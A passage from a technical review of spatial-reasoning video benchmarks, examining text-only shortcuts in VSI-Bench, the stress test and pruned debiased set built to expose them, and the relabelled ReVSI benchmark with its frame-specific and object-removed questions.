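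But the baseline doesn't use the video either. It scored 34.0%, so a blind model can do at least that well if it knows which answers are common, which GPT-4o had no way of knowing. An ordinary blind test therefore measures how well a model's usual answers happen to match the benchmark's. LongVILA-8B, for example, scored 47.5% on counting without video because it often answered "2". Blind models also did clearly better than the baseline on object sizes, probably because they had learned the usual sizes of things from text.

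Low blind scores don't rule out shortcut answers, because models can learn the benchmark's answer patterns in training. Developers often train models on questions of the same kind, and the templates are public.

### Training on the test questions

Brown and colleagues therefore train the blind model, which never receives a picture or video, on the test questions. Their Test-set Stress-Test splits the questions at random into five parts. A language model, Qwen2-7B, trains on the question text and answers from four parts, then answers the fifth. For VSI-Bench, it trains on about 4,100 questions and answers the other 1,030 or so. This is repeated for each part, starting from the original Qwen2-7B every time, so each question is answered by a model that wasn't trained on it.

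The score for a numerical answer is its MRA. The score for a multiple-choice question is the probability that the model assigns to the correct option, so a model that assigns it 60% gets 0.6 points. The main result is the gain over the same model's score before training.

The blind score rose by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, to about 43%, and by 13.1 points on CV-Bench. CV-Bench has 2,638 questions about counts, positions, depth and distance in photographs. *Cambrian-1* generated them from existing labels and then inspected them by hand. On MMMU, as noted in the first section, the model learned little from the other questions.

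These figures come from the revised paper of October 2026. The project page by Brown and colleagues still shows the first version's higher gains of 31.4 points on VSI-Bench, 33.3 on CV-Bench and 8.6 on MMMU. The order of the benchmarks is nearly the same in both versions, but the gains are quite different in size.

About half of the gain on VSI-Bench could come from learning the most frequent answer for each task. The untrained model scored about 25%, and always giving that answer would raise the score to roughly 34%. To reach 43%, the model had to use something more specific, such as which objects a question names.

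The gain on CV-Bench is less certain. The untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave such answers the credit expected from guessing. Counting them as wrong would have raised the gain to 18.4 points, but part of that gain would have come from the model learning to answer with a letter. The gain also varied across repeated runs, from about 13 to 18 points.

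### Which patterns there are to learn

A language model doesn't show which patterns it has picked up, so Brown and colleagues built a second version of the test with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The forest receives features that a person defined for each task, such as the object's category, its average size in the training questions, or how often an object was the correct option.

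For object sizes, the forest scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most frequent answer. Nearly all of its predictions rested on a single feature, the average size of the category. This works well for some objects and badly for others. The table shows the credit for always guessing the average, calculated from the means and standard deviations that Brown and colleagues report:

| Object | Average (cm) | Standard deviation (cm) | Credit if the object is one deviation larger | Credit if it is one deviation smaller |
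|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 90.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bed | 216.1 | 17.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Radiator | 146.3 | 110.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ceiling light | 71.8 | 55.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

A question about the size of a dishwasher hardly tests vision, since almost any dishwasher is within 5% of the average size. Radiators vary more, so questions about their size are a much better test.

In a separate experiment, *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) averaged the sizes recorded in VSI-Bench and added these averages to the prompt of LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, which also received the video. The model's score rose from 47% to 64% on object sizes and from 24% to 38% on room sizes. Unlike the Test-set Stress-Test, this experiment held nothing out, so each average included the answer to the question being asked, which is a strong hint when a category has few questions.

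The same experiment raised the score on absolute distances from 14% to 61%, which is higher than the 50.2% that Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking reached in 2026. This is hard to explain, because knowing the lengths of a sofa and a bed doesn't tell a model how far apart they are. I would not rely much on this figure until someone has reproduced it.

A random split can put some questions about a video in training and others in the test. A model can then learn from one question that the suitcase appears before the kettle and use this to answer another about the same video, though it wouldn't help with a new video. Brown and colleagues checked for this by keeping all questions about a scene in the same part of the split. The forest's overall score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, mostly because it did worse on appearance order. The patterns in counts and object sizes remained. The language model's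 gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so shared scenes explain little of it.

### Ten thousand more questions from the same generator

A developer who trains on similar questions can learn the same patterns without ever seeing the test. Brown and colleagues showed this by running VSI-Bench's seven templates on other scenes from the same three collections, which gave them 10,000 training questions. They used these to fine-tune LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model:

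| Score on VSI-Bench (%) | With video | Without video | Vision-blind gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Gain | 20.4 | 18.8 | 1.6 |

The model improved almost as much when it couldn't see the rooms, so the first column alone doesn't show that it became much better at understanding them.

Only a point or two of the 20.4-point gain is evidence of better vision. The other 18.8 points may not all have come from shortcuts, because the fine-tuned model may have learned both to judge the length of a bed from the video and to guess it from the word "bed". It would then get the question right with or without the video, and the gap between the two scores would not reflect the new skill.

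Papers disagree on whether such gains carry over to other benchmarks. According to *Beyond 3D VQAs*, two models specialised in spatial questions, SpaceR-7B and ViLaSR-7B, scored 14.2 and 12.7 points higher on VSI-Bench than the models they were built from, but lower on three other spatial benchmarks, including MMSI-Bench. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, measured 27.4% and 30.2% for the two models on MMSI-Bench, against 26.8% for the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These are improvements of 0.6 and 3.4 points, far smaller than those on VSI-Bench.

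### Pruning the questions

The Test-set Stress-Test also scores each question by the credit the blind model earned on it. Iterative Bias Pruning removes a batch of the highest-scoring questions from the benchmark, retrains the blind model on the rest, and repeats this until the scores are low enough or a set number of questions is gone. It has to retrain the model because each removal changes the patterns in the remaining questions. For example, removing many questions with the answer "2" makes "2" a worse guess for the rest.

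Brown and colleagues made the published set, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with hand-written filters for each type of question instead of this automatic procedure. They decided how many questions to remove from each type, and removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions in total (54%). The fine-tuned model's blind score fell from 44.7% to 32.0% and its score with video fell from 57.1% to 48.7%, so the gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points.

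To check that this was not just an effect of having fewer questions, they also removed 54% of the questions at random, ten times over. The table compares this with the hand-filtered set and with several automatic versions:

| How questions were removed | Questions left | Vision-blind gap |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 5,130 | 12.4 |
| At random | 2,362 | 12.4 on average |
| Automatically, ranking all numerical and all multiple-choice questions separately | 4,130 | 12.4 |
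| Automatically, same share of every type | 2,360 | 14.1 |
| Automatically, same numbers per type as by hand | 2,362 | 14.5 and 14.7 |
| By hand | 2,362 | 16.7 |

The standard deviation across the random samples was only about 0.6 points, so chance can't explain the result for the hand-filtered set. The automatic versions worked less well, and one had no effect on the gap.

The filters also changed what the benchmark tests:

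| Question type | Before | After | Removed (%) | Share before (%) | Share after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size | 953 | 353 | 63.0 | 18.6 | 14.9 |
| Absolute distance | 834 | 434 | 48.0 | 16.3 | 18.4 |
| Relative distance | 710 | 310 | 56.3 | 13.8 | 13.1 |
| Appearance order | 618 | 318 | 48.5 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Counting | 565 | 251 | 55.6 | 11.0 | 10.6 |
| Direction, easy | 217 | 212 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
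| Direction, medium | 378 | 54 | 85.7 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Direction, hard | 373 | 116 | 68.9 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Room size | 288 | 200 | 30.6 | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| Route planning | 194 | 114 | 41.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

Easy direction questions, which have only two possible answers, went from less than a quarter of the direction questions to more than half. This kind of shift doesn't seem to have widened the gap by leaving more of the types where video helps most, because removing questions at random, at the same rates per type, left the gap at 12.4 points. However, the shift makes it hard to compare a model's overall score on the two sets.

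Pruning can also replace one shortcut with another. Suppose the counting filter had removed every question with the answer "2". It would have removed about 300 of the 565 questions, close to the 314 actually removed. About 48% of the remaining 265 would have the answer "3", and always answering "3" would also earn half a point on each question whose answer is "4". Brown and colleagues acknowledge that pruning can create new patterns like this, and they did not repeat the stress test on the pruned set. Many of the old patterns also remain, since the fine-tuned model still scores 32.0% blind.

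As a further check, they pruned 900 MMMU questions down to 800. The gap for another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range for random removal, as expected if MMMU has few patterns to remove.

### Reading scores on the pruned set

Developers now report scores on VSI-Bench-Debiased to show that their models don't rely on shortcuts. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) presents a loss of "only 6.3 points" as confirmation of robust spatial ability. Cai and colleagues argue that their model, SenseNova-SI, relies less on text than Cambrian-S-7B because it loses less. The table sets these results beside some of those that Brown and colleagues obtained:

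| Model | VSI-Bench (%) | Debiased (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseNova-SI (8B), 32 frames | 68.7 | 62.8 | 5.9 |
| Cambrian-S-7B, 32 frames | 63.6 | 55.6 | 8.0 |
| Ouro-Spatial-8B | 63.3 | 57.0 | 6.3 |
| Ouro-Spatial-4B | 62.7 | 56.4 | 6.3 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, fine-tuned | 57.1 | 48.7 | 8.4 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 45.3 | 38.4 | 6.9 |
| InternVL3-9B | 43.6 | 41.5 | 2.1 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, not fine-tuned | 37.0 | 31.9 | 5.1 |

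The number of points a model loses is a poor measure of how much it relies on shortcuts. LLaVA-Video-7B lost 5.1 points before being trained on any of the 10,000 training questions, and InternVL2.5-26B, a general model, lost more than SenseNova-SI. Some of the loss must come from the change in question types, and some from removing questions that are easy even without shortcuts.

The gap between scores with and without video is more informative, but it requires a blind test of the same model on both sets. Among the seven models Brown and colleagues tested this way, the gap widened most for a pre-release version of Cambrian-S (from 19.2 to 26.0 points) and for the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video. These two models also had the highest blind scores on the original questions. The gap hardly changed for the models with the lowest blind scores, which makes sense if removing the patterns lowers scores only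 for models that have learned them.

### Objections to the stress test

Training on 10,000 new questions raised LLaVA-Video's blind score by 18.8 points without any test answers, so most of what can be learned from the test questions can apparently also be learned from the generator. This is good evidence against the concern that the 17.9-point gain might overstate what shortcuts contribute to real scores, since a model under evaluation doesn't normally train on the test answers. The concern is stronger for a benchmark without a public generator or similar training data.

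Answers can also leak into the probe by accident. For example, one feature of the random forest might be how often a question's correct answer was also correct for the same objects in training. Computing this feature for a held-out question requires its correct answer, so the feature reveals information about that answer. Brown and colleagues excluded such features from their revised results. They suggest checking for leaks by shuffling the answers to the held-out questions, which should not change any feature.

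The probes also differ on which questions are bad. The language model's 200 worst questions and the forest's 1,000 worst had 68 in common, compared with about 39 expected for random selections of those sizes. Replacing Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B changed about 40% of the 1,000 questions ranked worst. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct pruned set. The overall gain is therefore more trustworthy than the judgment that any one question is bad.

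Knowing the usual size of things may not be a shortcut. Yang and colleagues count such knowledge as part of spatial reasoning. People who know that a drinks can is about 12 cm tall can use it to judge the size of objects next to it. Hudson and Manning defended the common answers in GQA on similar grounds. But comparing an object with a can requires looking at the picture, while recalling the usual length of a bed doesn't. A benchmark can still test comparison, and prevent answers from recall, by asking about objects whose size varies, such as radiators.

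The most serious limitation is that a low blind score proves very little, for the reason given in the first section. Feng and colleagues give an even simpler example than the code words described there. They copied each pair of sentences three times, once for each possible answer, and replaced the first sentence with the answer. A model that reads both sentences can copy the answer, but a model that reads only the second can't beat chance. The equivalent in VSI-Bench would be a video with the correct answer written on the wall.

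Filtering questions against a blind model has the same weakness. Feng and colleagues point to SWAG, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a sentence. The wrong options were selected so that a group of simple classifiers, some of which saw only part of the input, could not tell them from the right one. BERT, a stronger model that saw the full input, then solved the test easily.

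VSI-Bench may well contain shortcuts that depend on the video. A model could identify the object closest to the bed by choosing the option that most often appears in the same frame as the bed, without working out any distances. It could count chairs by taking the largest number visible in one frame. Training a text-only model on the test questions cannot reveal either shortcut. Finding them requires changing the video, for example by removing the frames that show the objects in question, as *ReVSI* does.

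## ReVSI: the same tasks rebuilt, and videos without the objects asked about

Pruning VSI-Bench removes predictable questions but leaves the labels unchanged. *ReVSI* (ICML 2026) replaces the labels too. It identifies two faults that no change of templates could fix: the answers come from 3D scans that often disagree with the videos, and many questions are about objects that don't appear in the frames a model receives.

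### Labels that disagree with the video

A scan is a reconstruction of a room, and it can have holes, blurred shapes and stray points. The people who labelled the scans behind VSI-Bench worked on these reconstructions instead of the videos, so they missed some objects that the videos clearly show and gave others the wrong name or size.

The ReVSI team inspected every VSI-Bench question about counts, object sizes and room sizes. Some counts were wrong, and others, such as counts of shoes, were ambiguous. Some of the heights given for doors and windows were implausible. Room areas were often wrong in open spaces such as libraries, because a program had computed them from noisy scan points. The team didn't check the other tasks in this way, but distances and directions depend on the same object labels.

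These errors lower the scores of accurate models. If stray points stretch the box around a 90 cm armchair to 110 cm, a model that correctly answers 90 is counted as 18% off and scores 0.7 under MRA, the partial-credit score for numerical answers. A model that has learned the sizes typical of these scans could score higher than one that measures well.

### Questions about objects the model never sees

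VSI-Bench's answers describe the whole video, which may have thousands of frames, but most models receive only 16 to 128 of them. ReVSI checked how many questions remain valid when a model gets 16, 32 or 64 evenly spaced frames. It assumed every recorded answer was right for the full video, to separate this problem from the label errors.

| Questions still valid (%) | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
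|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 76 | 88 | 94 |
| Absolute distance | 77 | 92 | 97 |
| Object size | 86 | 96 | 98 |
| Relative distance | 54 | 80 | 92 |
| Relative direction | 70 | 90 | 96 |
| Appearance order | 28 | 48 | 70 |
| All six tasks | 67 | 84 | 92 |

With fewer frames, some questions can't be answered because an object is missing, and the answers to others change. With 16 frames, 535 of the 565 counting questions can still be answered, but the recorded answer is right for only 432. If a video shows four chairs and the 16 frames show three, a model that counts perfectly answers "3" and scores 0.5.

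A model can earn credit on an unanswerable question only by guessing, so testing with few frames favours models that guess well. Many developers train and test with 32 frames or fewer, but ReVSI recommends at least 64 for scans of this kind.

### New labels, templates and answers

*ReVSI* covers 381 scenes from five collections, while VSI-Bench uses three collections. Team members corrected the labels by hand, comparing each scan with its video. They adjusted the boxes around objects, added missing objects and drew the outlines of rooms. If an annotator was unsure what something was, GPT-5.2 named it from cropped pictures, and the team discarded the object if no clear agreement was possible. The corrected labels cover 5,365 objects with 504 different names, compared with 3,185 objects and 65 names in VSI-Bench.

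The questions are new as well. The team dropped the appearance-order task, which they regard as a test of memory for time more than of space, and changed the other seven. The last two columns of the table give the score for always giving the most frequent answer:

| Task | Main changes | VSI-Bench (%) | ReVSI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Some answers are 1; some questions ask for the total of two kinds of object | 62.1 | 52.2 |
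| Absolute distance | None under 1 m, fewer between 1 and 3 m | 32.0 | 40.1 |
| Object size | Few objects of the usual size | 29.9 | 17.4 |
| Room size | Outlines drawn by hand; some questions ask only about the main room | 33.1 | 20.9 |
| Relative distance | "Farthest" as well as "closest" | 25.1 | 25.8 |
| Relative direction | "Facing away from" as well as "facing"; no questions with only two options | 47.9 | 31.9 |
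| Route planning | New routes | 28.4 | 30.2 |

For object sizes, ReVSI uses a form of rejection sampling. It leaves out objects whose size hardly varies, such as beds and dishwashers, and keeps only 5% of refrigerators between 170 and 200 cm tall. If 80 of 100 refrigerators fall in that range, four of them remain alongside the 20 unusual ones. A model that always gives the usual height is then nearly right for 17% of refrigerators instead of 80%. But training a model on questions sampled this way would teach it a new pattern, that refrigerators are rarely of normal height.

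The fixed guess for absolute distance scores higher in ReVSI than in VSI-Bench. A guess of 3 m earns some credit whenever the true distance is between 2 and 6 m, and removing short distances puts more answers in that range. The same scoring rule makes long distances easier for models, since an error of 30 cm earns nothing when the true distance is 50 cm but 0.8 when the true distance is 3 m. This is why most models also score higher on distances in ReVSI, so the increase isn't evidence that they judge distances better than people had thought.

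The counting baseline is still high. Always giving the same number earns 52.2%, more than any open model in the comparison scored.

The last repair is a separate set of questions and answers for each of 16 frames, 32 frames, 64 frames and the whole video. If only three of four chairs appear in the 16 selected frames, the correct count in the 16-frame set is 3. An object counts as visible if it fills more than 5% of at least one frame, and a person decides the remaining cases. The 16-frame set leaves out room size and route planning, which need a fuller view of the scene.

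### How the rankings changed

On VSI-Bench, the best open models appeared to count much better than Google's and OpenAI's. On ReVSI the order is reversed. The table covers models from 2025. Its averages leave out appearance order on VSI-Bench, so that both cover the same seven tasks:

| Model | Counting, VSI-Bench (%) | Counting, ReVSI (%) | Average, VSI-Bench (%) | Average, ReVSI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
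| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.0 | 46.9 | 61.8 | 53.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.9 | 43.8 | 60.8 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.0 | 40.4 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 60.1 | 57.2 | 60.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.7 | 43.3 | 55.4 | 47.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.6 | 65.7 | 51.6 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 56.2 | 47.4 | 50.9 |

To save money, the team tested the Gemini models and GPT-5.2 on only 1,093 questions, about 16% of ReVSI. If the questions are split evenly among the tasks, each task has about 156, and the standard error on a multiple-choice task is about four percentage points. Small differences between these models could therefore be due to chance, but the changes in counting scores are too large to dismiss.

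It is harder to tell which repair caused them, because the labels, templates, answer distributions and frames all changed together. A breakdown by template helps. It also includes two models fine-tuned on spatial questions, VLM-3R-7B and Cambrian-S-7B:

| Accuracy on ReVSI (%) | Count one kind | Count two kinds | Closest | Farthest | Facing | Facing away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68.6 | 43.8 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 32.0 | 37.8 |
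| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.3 | 61.9 | 73.0 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.4 | 31.4 | 68.2 | 39.3 | 50.0 | 17.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 67.6 | 19.9 | 66.6 | 48.2 | 66.2 | 25.6 |
| VLM-3R-7B | 58.4 | 24.8 | 67.3 | 25.6 | 84.3 | 14.6 |
| Cambrian-S-7B | 61.8 | 35.0 | 67.4 | 6.7 | 77.0 | 20.0 |

On questions about one kind of object, the only counting questions in VSI-Bench, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 62.4%, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro. This is 12 points below its VSI-Bench score, while its combined score fell by 27 points. The rest of the drop, and the reversal between the two models, comes from the new questions, which ask for the total of two kinds of object. Qwen may score low on these because it tends to answer with small numbers, overlooks one of the two kinds, or miscounts when there are more objects. ReVSI attributes the open models' high counting scores on VSI-Bench to answers based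 on expectation. That may well be right, but the fall in the combined score is not strong evidence for it.

Qwen3-VL-32B's counting score rose with the number of frames, from 38.5% with 16 to 42.2% with 32 and 46.9% with 64. InternVL3.5-8B's score stayed between 43.3% and 43.8%, as one would expect if the model hardly used the extra frames. This comparison is only suggestive, because the questions also differ between the three sets.

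### Smaller gains from fine-tuning

The ReVSI team compared several fine-tuned models with the general models they were built from. The table gives the gains in average score, again for the tasks that both benchmarks share:

| Fine-tuned model | Built from | Gain on VSI-Bench (points) | Gain on ReVSI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-3R-7B | LLaVA-Video-7B | 27.5 | 19.3 |
| VST-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.4 | 13.8 |
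| Spatial-MLLM-4B, 820,000 examples | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 24.1 | 17.2 |
| Spatial-MLLM-4B, 135,000 examples | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20.6 | 16.8 |
| SpaceR-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.5 | −3.4 |

Every model except SpaceR kept more than half of its gain. Some of the remaining gain may not come from spatial ability either. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 1.5% on absolute distances in ReVSI, where a fixed guess scores about 40%, which suggests that its answers had the wrong scale or format. VLM-3R scored 61.6% on the same task, and this difference accounts for nearly nine of the 19 points it gained.

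The choice of benchmark can mislead a developer. For the two Spatial-MLLM models, six times as much training data added 3.5 points on VSI-Bench but only 0.4 on ReVSI. The ReVSI team suspects that most of these models were trained on data made with VSI-Bench's method, including its faulty labels, and so may have learned the errors.

The new templates expose a different weakness. Cambrian-S-7B answered 67.4% of the questions about the closest object correctly but only 6.7% of those about the farthest, where random guessing would get about 24%. A score so far below chance suggests that the model usually still chose the closest object. Similarly, VLM-3R got 84.3% of the "facing" questions right but only 14.6% of the "facing away" questions, where treating "facing away" as "facing" reverses the answer. Both models seem to have learned something about where objects are, but they use it to answer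 the question they were trained on instead of the one asked. In the CLOSURE tests on CLEVR, a few dozen examples could teach a model a combination missing from its training data, and that may be enough here too.

### Removing the objects in question

ReVSI's visibility labels also make it possible to remove the evidence for an answer. For each counting question, the team deleted every frame that shows an object named in the question, then selected 16 of the remaining frames. If the question is about chairs, the model sees the rest of the kitchen but no chair, and the correct answer is 0. In a second version, all 16 frames are black. In a third, the model sees the first frame of the altered video 16 times. The table gives the share of 997 questions that models answered with exactly 0:

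| Correct answers (%) | Objects removed | Black video | One frame repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.0 | 99.2 | 89.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.3 | 94.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.8 | 99.8 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.5 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 47.7 | 0.0 | 49.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 9.1 | 1.2 | 45.0 |
| SpaceR-7B, fine-tuned | 8.1 | 14.6 | 24.3 |
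| VLM-3R-7B, fine-tuned | 4.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| VST-7B, fine-tuned | 1.1 | 0.4 | 8.7 |
| Cambrian-S-7B, fine-tuned | 1.1 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Spatial-MLLM-4B (820,000), fine-tuned | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Fine-tuning made models much less accurate on questions about objects missing from the video. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 55.8% of these questions correctly, but SpaceR and VST, both fine-tuned from it, answered only 8.1% and 1.1% correctly. LLaVA-Video scored 47.7%, and VLM-3R, which was fine-tuned from it, scored 4.1%.

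ReVSI describes this as severe overfitting and disregard of the visual input, but part of it has a simpler explanation. VSI-Bench's generator never produces counting questions about objects that are absent or occur only once, so a model trained on similar questions may never have seen 0 as a correct answer. It may have learned to answer 2 or more whatever the video shows. The results on black videos support this explanation. Those videos contain no kitchen that could suggest chairs, yet four of the five fine-tuned models in the table almost never answered 0. The test with the objects removed therefore can't show whether the scenery misled these four models, because they would rarely have answered 0 anyway.

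The results for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-32B are more informative because both models can answer 0, as they did for nearly every black video. Qwen still gave a positive number for half of the videos without the objects. It may have relied on kitchens usually having chairs, or it may have mistaken a stool for a chair. The repeated frame caused far fewer errors than 16 different ones, but this fits both explanations, since different frames show more of the kitchen and more objects to mistake for chairs.

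The question's wording adds to the uncertainty, because it asks how many chairs are in the scene, and a few frames may not show the whole scene. A model that infers two chairs from a dining table might be guessing sensibly about the part it can't see. People evidently took the question to be about what the frames show. "I can't tell" would also be a reasonable answer, but the instructions ask for a single number.

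A model that always answers 0 would score 100% on this test, since 0 is always the correct answer. The test could prevent this by pairing each altered video with the original and requiring both answers to be right, as MUSIC-AVQA v2.0 does with its yes/no pairs.

### Object sizes from a black screen

For object sizes, the team told the models to answer from visual evidence in the video and compared their scores on the real videos with their scores on black ones.

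| Score on object size (%) | Real video | Black video |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 70.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.3 | 0.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65.0 | 50.3 |

InternVL3.5-8B got more than three quarters of its usual score without any visual input, even though ReVSI leaves out most objects of the usual size and a single fixed answer for all objects scores only about 17%. The sampling therefore removed much of the statistical shortcut but not the knowledge-based one, partly because MRA gives partial credit for approximate answers. If a refrigerator is 150 cm tall and a model answers 180 cm, its error is 20% and it still scores 0.6.

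The Qwen models' near-zero scores on black videos don't prove that they measure objects in the real ones. They probably answered 0 or another number that earns no credit. With a real video, the same models could recognise the refrigerator and recall its usual height. The two families score about the same on real videos, so the test may separate models more by how they respond to a black screen than by how they estimate size. A more direct test would score refrigerators of usual and unusual height separately, as GQA-OOD does with common and rare answers.

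InternVL3.5 consistently answered "2" to counting questions about black videos, which earns credit on VSI-Bench but not on this test. The answer format can also help a blind model. If multiple-choice questions list volumes in increasing order and the correct one is always in the middle, the model can get every question right.

### Do gains on VSI-Bench carry over?

*Beyond 3D VQAs*, a paper from May 2026, argues that fine-tuning on spatial questions mostly teaches the habits of a benchmark. One part of its evidence is the experiment described in the previous section, which put the average sizes from VSI-Bench's own answers into the prompt. The same experiment also included a larger model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-72B:

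| Score on VSI-Bench (%) | Object size | Room size | Absolute distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model | 47 | 24 | 14 |
| 7B model with averages | 64 | 38 | 61 |
| 72B model | 57 | 36 | 23 |
| 72B model with averages | 65 | 46 | 57 |
| VLM-3R-7B, fine-tuned | 69 | 67 | 49 |

The averages helped the larger model less with object sizes, perhaps because it had already learned many of them. They brought both models close to VLM-3R on this task, so having learned the averages could account for most of VLM-3R's advantage there. On room size, however, VLM-3R scored 21 points more than the larger model did with the average room size in its prompt, so VLM-3R must have learned more than the average. The unexplained jump in absolute distance scores occurred in the larger model too. Plausible numbers in the prompt might correct the scale of a model's estimates, but a fixed guess earns only 32% on this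 task.

The paper's reported losses on other benchmarks, which the previous section compared with conflicting results, reach 7.7%.

The paper's own method uses no spatial questions and instead trains a model to recognise the same physical point in different frames of a video and track its depth. This raised LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B's counting score on VSI-Bench from 23.5% to 52.5%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to recognise objects it had already counted. When they turned the same point data into questions and answers for training, the score was only 21.4%. But always answering "2" scores 62%, so a model could gain 29 points just by giving that answer more often. ReVSI's counting questions, especially those about two kinds of object, would be a better test.

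*Ouroboros-Spatial* argues, by contrast, that training on generated spatial questions can produce real improvement. One copy of a model uses a scene's frames and labels to write questions, along with programs that compute the answers. It then rejects questions that can be answered without seeing the scene, such as how many bathtubs a room has. A second copy trains on the rest, and the first uses the second's results to write questions of suitable difficulty. After training on 25,600 questions, the 4-billion-parameter version gained 9.9 points on VSI-Bench and the 8-billion-parameter version gained 6.8. A model trained on the same number of questions from an existing template-based collection gained only 4.6.

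The main argument that the new models really improved is that their scores drop only slightly on VSI-Bench-Debiased, the pruned set discussed in the previous section. But the paper compares those scores with the same models' scores on the full set, not with the original models' scores on the pruned set, so it doesn't show how much of the gain survived. The pruned set also keeps VSI-Bench's old labels. About a third of the gain on the full set comes from questions about room size, whose answers a program computed from noisy scans. The training scenes come from the same three collections, so the models may partly have learned how those scans misrepresent rooms. Testing the models on ReVSI's hand-drawn outlines would help settle whether they did.

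Results on five other spatial benchmarks are better evidence that the improvement is real, but the gains there are small. The average score rose by 1.5 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger one, and each model improved on four of the five benchmarks.

Later results suggest that the difference between the two benchmarks persists for at least some specialised models. *DK-VLM* (2026) reports a model that scores 74.3% on VSI-Bench and 58.3% on ReVSI with 32 frames. *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* uses Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking without any fine-tuning and reports 61.4% and 60.2%. DK-VLM's model therefore leads by about 13 points on VSI-Bench but trails by about two on ReVSI. The averages cover slightly different tasks and the number of frames differs, but neither difference is likely to explain a reversal of this size.

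Specialised training can also raise scores on ReVSI. *Render to Reason* (2026) trains models to predict what a scene contains from a new viewpoint, which helped more with distances and layout than with counting. The model in *SpatialSpeak* (2026) first learns to reconstruct scenes from several views, then to use that geometry in written reasoning. It averages 62.8% on ReVSI, two points more than Gemini 3 Pro. Part of its training data comes from earlier collections of spatial questions, so a model trained on such questions can still score highly on the rebuilt benchmark.
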